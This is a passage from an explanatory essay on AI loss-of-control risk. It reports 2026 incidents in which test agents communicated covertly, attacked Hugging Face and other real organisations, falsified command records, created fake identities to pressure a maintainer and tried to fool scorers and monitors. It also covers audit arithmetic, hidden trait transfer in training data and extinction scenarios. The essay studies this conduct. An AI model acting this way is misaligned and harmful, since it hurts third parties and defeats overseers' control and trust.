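Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different philosophical objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They argue that when people predict machines will surpass them, they mean general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's own aims. But when Bostrom says that any level of intelligence can be combined with any aim, he means only skill at achieving given ends. Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument can't rely on both meanings. One possible answer is that a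 machine could be able to question its aims without anything making it change them, as a skilled lawyer can explain why a client is wrong and still argue the client's case.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of cyberattack skills. Each agent had to break into a test program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Errors in the test made some tasks impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

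The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had not originally planned the attack. Within four hours of their first contact, they had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly inferred from the published description of the test that the scorer would reject such answers, and hundreds of them then spent days looking for ways to deceive it. Many took part in the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

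One agent coordinated much of the work. While active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the message board, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that originated with it. Some agents ended their runs to gather information for the rest, at the risk of failing their tasks. Others learned to falsify the record of their commands. More than 7 per cent of the records in METR's data contain such falsifications, all of which were small trials.

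In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An unreleased internal OpenAI model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did roughly 5 per cent.

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 6 per cent of the agents used the message board, and those that did usually had impossible tasks. But the vast majority of those active on the board on 11 July joined the attack. Misconduct was therefore uncommon across the whole test but nearly universal in one group whose members could communicate and faced the same obstacle.

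The case is also relevant to Drexler's proposal. Each agent had a single bounded task, but its behaviour did not stay bounded once the separation between agents failed. However, these were general-purpose agents running for days, whereas Drexler described narrow services.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' admission that "these agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". The investigation also did not cover the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' compromise of some of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

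The computer scientist Stuart Russell was referring to the damage at OpenAI when he spoke of "significant loss of control events". A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control of part of its computing for some days, but it did not suffer the kind of loss that matters for humanity's future, which is a lasting inability to correct or replace the machines.

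### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor.

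Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as unrelated to the exercise.

In July, Anthropic called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that Claude had believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that judgment, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

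Anthropic's researchers had also rerun parts of the Mythos 5 case with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favoured whatever conclusion let the model continue. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

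Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of those runs probably never gave the model a comparable opportunity. A low overall rate is therefore compatible with a very high rate in some circumstances. In a simulation built to resemble the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while its successor Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how often they would misbehave in a real one.

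In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it published the Mythos 5 record for others to examine and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The assessment doesn't cover what the same model did in tests run by the British government.

### The 122 runs in Britain

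The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge over a total of 122 runs, with internet access deliberately left open and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
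| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

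Nine runs in 43 is about 21 per cent, but the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions it had left behind. Some runs also had faulty instructions that implied no permitted solution existed. Those instructions can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside it. AISI can't say with certainty when the agents were treating the events as real.

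### Exceeding authority and wanting power

The incidents are good evidence that capable agents will exceed their authority to complete a task, sometimes by deceiving people. They also fit Bostrom's account of intermediate aims. To get a passing score, the agents at OpenAI gathered credentials, recruited help and tried to alter the records that might disqualify them, although nobody had instructed them to do any of this.

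The agents that ended their own runs don't fit the simplest idea of a drive to survive, but their behavior is consistent with Bostrom's version, in which an agent values staying in operation only as far as that serves its aim.

None of the investigators found an agent whose aim outlasted its task. Arguments about AI takeover usually depend on a system that pursues the same goal for months or years, whereas an agent that breaks rules to pass a test may have no further use for power once the test is over. No one has yet observed a system with such a lasting goal. The incidents don't rule one out, since a patient system would avoid being caught in an evaluation, but counting them adds little evidence either way. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The problem recurs across developers,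 but its frequency can't be calculated without the number of ordinary runs.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation at OpenAI, was surprised by the attack. Writing in a personal capacity on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

Even narrow aims might be dangerous if the agents became more capable. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Whether that happens depends on how fast attackers and defenders improve. When several large American computer systems failed in November, the Homeland Security secretary told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible.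 The investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

### Would people notice in time?

Carlsmith estimates that even after AI systems have done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, people are more likely than not to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident. They distinguish capability from power and argue that people can keep control of very capable systems by limiting their access, monitoring them and building in ways to shut them down, as engineers do with other hazardous technology. The table shows how long the people running the tests took to notice the 2026 incidents.

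| Case | When the agents acted | When the testers noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August |
| AISI's runs | 25–28 July | 28 July |

Ordinary precautions worked in several cases. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of an alert from its general security monitoring. The registry that hosted Mythos 5's package automatically removed it after about an hour, and Hugging Face detected its intruders before OpenAI knew that they were its own. But Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and the two affected organisations it initially managed to reach had not noticed anything.

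A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the records of its incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but one type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. It accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated and no real harm could occur.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on trust growing slowly, which may protect a hospital better than an AI laboratory. A hospital can wait years for evidence before it lets a new system prescribe drugs, but a laboratory can put a new model to work on its successor as soon as training ends, long before any customer has tried it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased internal models caused the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

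Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can correct their mistakes by trial and error only if they survive them. Overseers can learn from a weaker machine's failed attempt to escape their control, but a much stronger machine might succeed on its first serious attempt. The incidents of 2026 all involved machines weaker than their overseers, so they show that people can recover from failures at this level of ability, but not how long the same methods will keep working.

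In November, METR judged that human researchers remained in control of Anthropic's research, but saw some signs that fully autonomous AI work would soon play a larger part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

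## Can safety work keep pace with machines that improve themselves?

Testers took between a few days and seven months to notice the 2026 incidents. If AI systems build their successors quickly, a laboratory could train several new generations in that time, each with help from a model whose faults nobody had found.

Ord describes other ways the loop could add to the danger. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, discussion inside the company or society's response. Each release would also be a larger jump, so people might never get to learn from the damage that moderately powerful systems do. And a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it.

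### Fifty successions

Suppose each AI system builds its successor, and a successor has a 0.99 chance of keeping the aims people intended if its predecessor had them. The chance of those aims lasting through 50 successions is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 0.61. If the chance at each succession is 0.999, the chance of them lasting through all 50 is 0.95.

Audits can make up much of the difference. If an audit catches nine in ten of the successors with wrong aims, and engineers train and audit a replacement for each one caught, then at the first rate a faulty model gets through about once in 1,000 successions. The chance of 50 good successions in a row rises from 0.61 to 0.95. The table shows what a second audit would add.

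| Share of missed faults that the second audit catches | Faulty successors that pass both | Chance that all 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths | 1 in 10,000 | 0.995 |
| Half | 1 in 2,000 | 0.975 |
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 0.951 |

The first row assumes that the audits are independent, so the second is as likely to catch a fault the first missed as any other fault. If both audits rely on the same model, or both depend on its written reasoning being accurate, they may overlook the same faults, in which case the second audit adds nothing.

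Audits also can't make up for a poor training method. If half of all new models had wrong aims, an audit that caught nine in ten of the faulty ones would still pass one faulty model for every ten good ones. The chance of 50 good successions in a row would be less than 1 per cent.

These figures assume that a fault missed by the audits is never repaired, but people might discover it in a later generation. If they have a 50% chance of repairing an inherited fault in each generation, the fiftieth system has the intended aims with probability 0.98 even without audits, although some earlier systems may not have had them. But repair depends on people controlling the next training run. A faulty system that helps to train and audit its successor could hide the fault or pass it on deliberately. The chance of repair could then fall towards zero, and the probability that the fiftieth system has the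 intended aims would fall back towards 0.61.

Successions may also succeed or fail together. If every generation uses the same training method, and the only risk is a 1 per cent chance that the method is unsound, there is a 99 per cent chance that the aims last through all 50 successions. So a laboratory has reason to keep a method that works and to audit it in as many different ways as it can. But a method that works on one generation may fail on a much more capable one. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities for real models.

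### Traits hidden in training data

A model can pass a fault to the next generation through the training data it writes. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model, the teacher, to act as if it were obsessed with cats while it continued sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a second model, the student, on the teacher's numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes picked up the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and answering in cat puns.

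Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in another small model, Google's Gemma-3-4B.

The trait in this example was harmless, and the teacher had it only because of an instruction. If a harmful trait can spread in the same way, a person could read every line of the training data and find nothing wrong. A second audit of the data would also miss the trait, but an audit of the student's behaviour might still catch it.

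The effect may be narrower than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method of adapting a model by training a small set of added parameters while leaving the original ones fixed. If that explanation is right, developers who train all of a model's parameters may avoid the problem. The explanation is hard to confirm for the OpenAI models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

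### Would a misaligned AI build its successor?

A misaligned AI would face the same problem as its makers, since it couldn't be sure that a more capable successor would share its aims. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) turns this into a general argument that self-improvement is less likely than most writers on AI risk assume. Salib uses words such as "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

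In one example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new system starts dismantling the hardware the old one runs on. Giving the new system the same aim may not help. If each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two compete for the same steel, and the new system is the stronger competitor.

An AI could modify itself instead of building a separate successor, but its aims might change in the process. In a shorter version of the paper for the Alignment Forum, Salib points out that the altered system would want to keep its new aims, so it wouldn't change back. The original would have to predict the change, which he doubts it could do without understanding its own workings much better.

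Whether a system holds back from self-improvement depends on which ability it gains first: improving itself, recognising the danger, or aligning a successor. Salib expects systems of roughly human ability to recognise the danger before they can align a successor. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around that point, "at least if AIs have their way".

AI companies may not let their systems refuse to build successors. A system doesn't need to want a successor to write code for one, and companies already have their models do this work. A system whose aims end with its current task would have no future goals to protect from a successor. One that did refuse might hide the refusal by doing poor research, which would slow self-improvement but could also spoil the safety research people had asked it to do.

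Refusal would also have to be nearly universal. If each of 100 systems independently had a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refused would be about 37%. Salib argues that AI systems could cooperate to stop any that didn't refuse, and that they could cooperate more easily than people can. But systems that cooperated that well would also be harder for people to control, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were.

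A misaligned AI might also find alignment easier than people do, because it could experiment on copies of itself. It might instead seek power without improving itself first. Salib accepts that such a system could still hack computers, deceive people or control weapons, so his argument rules out only one route to catastrophe.

### Could AI do the safety research?

AI that can do AI research might also do safety research. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, describes a path on which people control AI systems' motives and options well enough to put the systems to work, especially on making the next generation safe. Each generation would then make the next more likely to be safe.

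Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people can get AI to do safety work for them. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they consider tricking a misaligned AI into giving itself good goals. They think changing its goals could be about as hard as building an aligned AI from scratch, and that an AI able to make the change would probably recognize the trick.

Even AI researchers willing to do safety work can't speed up every part of it. Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to develop a model and eight to check it, with four months for analysis and four for long trials. If AI cuts development to four months and makes the analysis ten times as fast but can't shorten the trials, checking still takes 4.4 months, so the next model would be ready before the laboratory had finished checking the last one.

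In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of automated safety research on a small scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to build research agents, whose job was to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief;
- complying with harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks);
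- obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- exploiting a flawed measure of success;
- concealing uncertainty.

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then measured how far the method had closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the model trained with the leading method also scored higher than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

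For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours to propose their own methods. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pull ahead. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they tested roughly 150 methods and kept the best, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people build the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods. They add that researchers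 at leading laboratories might have done better.

Anthropic states in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the full report supports only a weaker claim. Its check could miss a fall of 11 percentage points or more. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten would fall by chance about once in a thousand, so some of the loss is probably real.

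A monitor also found that agents had tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents ran the same method again in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases the agent tried to disguise a plan that the rules banned. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these runs. However, the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share the researcher's blind spots, and the true rate of cheating could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but the company warns that future models may not.

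Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model work on a stronger one, which is closer to what recursive self-improvement would require. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data that closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in an early version of Opus 4.8, compared with 72 per cent for the released version after Anthropic's full safety training. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than half the gain that has typically come from doubling training compute. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could align a far more capable successor.

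### Is safety as easy to test as capability?

The agents succeeded on faults that somebody had already built a test for. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare faults may have no test, and that others may appear only when a model works for days, so finding them takes many long runs. They think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Keeping pace is difficult partly because showing that a fault is rare takes far more tests than measuring a model's average score. If a model gets about half of 200 questions right, a laboratory can estimate its accuracy to within about 7 percentage points. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 run in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs in which it never appears. Even those runs are reassuring only if they resemble real use and the model doesn't behave better because it recognises a test.

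After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, similar to the conditions in which its models misbehaved. That should help catch a recurrence, but Anthropic says the most worrying behaviour is still hard to identify before release.

Testing one agent at a time may miss problems that arise when agents work in teams. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Automated research relies on such teams, so a laboratory would have to test the team as well as the model.

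### Calls to slow the loop

If safety research can't keep up, people could slow the development of new models. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely based on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In the Scientific American article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the suggestion was genuine.

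In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down because every company and country is under competitive pressure not to do so alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

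In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities, citing the use of AI to build AI and the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally coordinating globally.

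Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Governments did not join them. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### What the laboratories did

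The table lists the main delays that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, autumn | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
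| Anthropic, November | Pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days per model |

OpenAI spent part of the September pause testing how its safeguards could fail, by having teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's account, in which agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

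In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

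Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security caused OpenAI significant costs and delays, and that the new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A pause can hold up safety research too, because that research uses the same models and computers. OpenAI gave safety work priority when it moved projects to more secure systems.

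OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. By late November the company had released a later version, Astra 6.2, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. The decision kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public but delayed a newer Astra by less than two months.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, which offset part of the delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

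Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company decides when its own safety work is good enough. The same blogger notes that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Independent evaluators inside the company could answer the objection about training dates if they could see the schedule and publish their findings.

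### How much time would a waiting period add?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. He wants Congress to turn some of those choices into law. One of his proposals would limit the speed of self-improvement by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* notes that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter. Amodei said the company may lengthen it.

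A compulsory wait before each succession sets a minimum generation time, which rules out growth without limit in finite time. Fifty successions would take at least 700 days, or almost two years, with a 14-day wait, and more than 12 years with a 90-day wait.

The effect on today's slower loop is smaller. If a generation takes four months, a 14-day wait lengthens it by about 12 per cent and would add a year over 26 generations. A 90-day wait would add a year over about four generations. Either wait adds less time if it overlaps with tests that the company would have run anyway. The older model can also keep doing research during the wait, and a waiting period does not limit how much more capable the next model may be.

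A company could also use the new model for safety research during the wait, since Anthropic's rule exempts alignment and security work. That would give safety research a head start with the best available tools. But someone has to decide which projects count as safety work, and some of those projects may also improve capabilities.

### Competition and delay

Delaying AI would do harm if the technology brings the benefits its developers expect. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He therefore rejects a complete halt. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

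ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines the fear that China would overtake America if America slowed down. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies released their models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This supports a modest slowdown without an agreement, though the 13-to-14-month estimate is hypothetical.

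Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risk very small.

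OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days and Anthropic's delay is about six weeks, while Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Even if the United States could use a lead of 13 or 14 months entirely for safety, it would have only the lower end of that range, with no time to spare if the research took longer than he expects.

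## How could loss of control end in human extinction?

Losing control of machines would not by itself kill anyone. An occupied country has lost control of its government, but most of its people usually survive, partly because the occupiers want their work and taxes. Extinction requires everyone to die, including people in hiding and on remote islands, or to stop having children. Loss of control could lead there by three routes:

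- **Deliberate removal:** machines kill people who stand in the way of their aims.
- **Side effects:** machine industry destroys the conditions people need to live, although no machine aims at this.
- **Gradual displacement:** people lose income and influence bit by bit, with no revolt by machines, until they can't obtain what they need.

### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't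 count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The team judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that ended the dinosaurs. Ordinary climate change would also leave places to live. The team could not rule out extinction from an engineered pandemic or from the deliberate release of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. However, a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

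Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for AI to bring about, but not impossible. An AI would need an aim that called for extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, and the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help. It would also have to keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had collapsed.

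In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) replies that RAND's study starts from the wrong place, because a conqueror rarely has to kill everyone to take over. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory argues that an AI could take control first, then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It also objects that RAND did not explain why an advanced AI would use only the three methods the study examined. One reader answered that critics should name another method.

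The Observatory is right that the order of events matters. An AI that already governed a society would control that society's physical systems and have little need to hide. It would still have to meet the other two of RAND's four requirements, which are an aim that called for extinction and the ability to carry on without people.

### Machines that still need people

If today's AI killed everyone, it would not survive for long itself. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that people run the power stations and make the spare parts. It estimates that an AI processor lasts five to seven years. If a sixth of the remaining processors failed each year, half would be gone in about four years, and the electricity would probably fail much sooner. Some of the knowledge needed to make new processors exists only in the minds of engineers in several countries.

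An AI might expect to work all this out afterwards, but its survival would then depend on skills it had never tested. Testing them first would mean running its own chip factories and power grid, which would be harder to hide than deception. An AI that didn't care about its survival might take the risk, but AI Impacts argues that a system without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power. One reader objected that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. Stockpiled parts, for example, would give an AI more time to learn.

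This protection would end once an AI population became self-sufficient, which Cotra (2026) defines in *Self-sufficient AI* as being able to keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. That requires full closure of the physical loop. Cotra thinks machines might reach that point within five years and are more likely than not to reach it within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI becomes self-sufficient within 20 years below 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks it may never happen. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he argues that a robot is of little use if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. He also thinks that if everyone who works in the world's chip factories disappeared, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart them, even with all the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra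 replies that companies will train AI on the workers' unwritten knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error. Neither has good data on the reliability of capable robots, since hardly any are in regular use.

Cotra's expectation about companies weakens the argument from AI Impacts. If owners automate mines, factories and repair work to save money, an AI would not have to test in secret whether it can operate without people, because people will already have built and tested the machines it would rely on. Those machines could supply everyone's needs, but they would also remove the AI's practical reason to keep anyone alive.

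While machines still need human workers, they have a reason to prevent human extinction, but not to keep everyone alive or to let anyone make decisions. Lee can imagine an AI running a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do as they are told, though he doubts they would put up with it. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to fill the gaps that robots leave. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because somebody has to be present at every mine and telephone pole. But even 80 million people would be only 1 per cent of humanity.

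### Extinction as a side effect

Vermeer writes that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. That is plausible for an economy of today's size, but machine industry might grow far larger. An industry that started at today's energy use would have to double a little over 12 times to use as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That would take about 12 years at one doubling a year, or about 27 years at Binder's slower rate of one every 2.2 years. Shortages of minerals might stop the growth earlier. But crops need sunlight too, so people could run out of food long before the industry reached that limit.

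*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes earlier work on how such an industry might arise. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagined a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to deal with one another because other automated companies respond faster. Once these companies supply everything they need, they don't depend on people as workers or customers and have no business reason to protect human life. Critch later argued that pollution, exhausted resources or war between such industries could then kill everyone.

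An industry that employs people has to keep them alive, because if it poisons the water around a mine, it loses its miners. Cotra notes that machines would have to adapt to the heat and pollution they produce, so a self-sufficient machine industry would still have some reason to limit environmental damage. But machines don't need drinking water, farmland or clean air, so an environment they could tolerate might be deadly to people.

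Extinction could happen this way even if the machines were not hostile, but only if people were unable to stop the expansion. If people could still close factories or ban chemicals, a growing industry would be a large but ordinary environmental problem.

### How a market could select machines that favour machines

Competition might displace people even if every machine were for sale and its owner could unplug it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how this could happen in a model of a competitive economy. In the model, machines make consumer goods and more machines, and each machine copies its software onto every machine it makes. People own the firms and a fixed supply of electricity, and the firms choose how much electricity to give each machine.

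An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism:

1. The economy has 100 machines, which each last for one production cycle. Each makes two units of output per cycle: one replacement for itself and one unit of consumer goods. People consume 100 units, the most that this economy can sustain.
2. A copying error creates a machine that makes 1.1 machines and only 0.9 units of goods.
3. Buyers can't tell its copies from other machines, so they pay the usual price and supply the usual electricity. Its descendants multiply by 1.1 in each cycle, while the other machines only replace themselves.
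4. Later errors that favour machines even more spread for the same reason. More machines now share the same electricity, so each produces less.
5. Growth stops at 300 machines. Each has a third of the original electricity and makes one unit of output, its own replacement.

Total output has risen from 200 units to 300, and people consume nothing.

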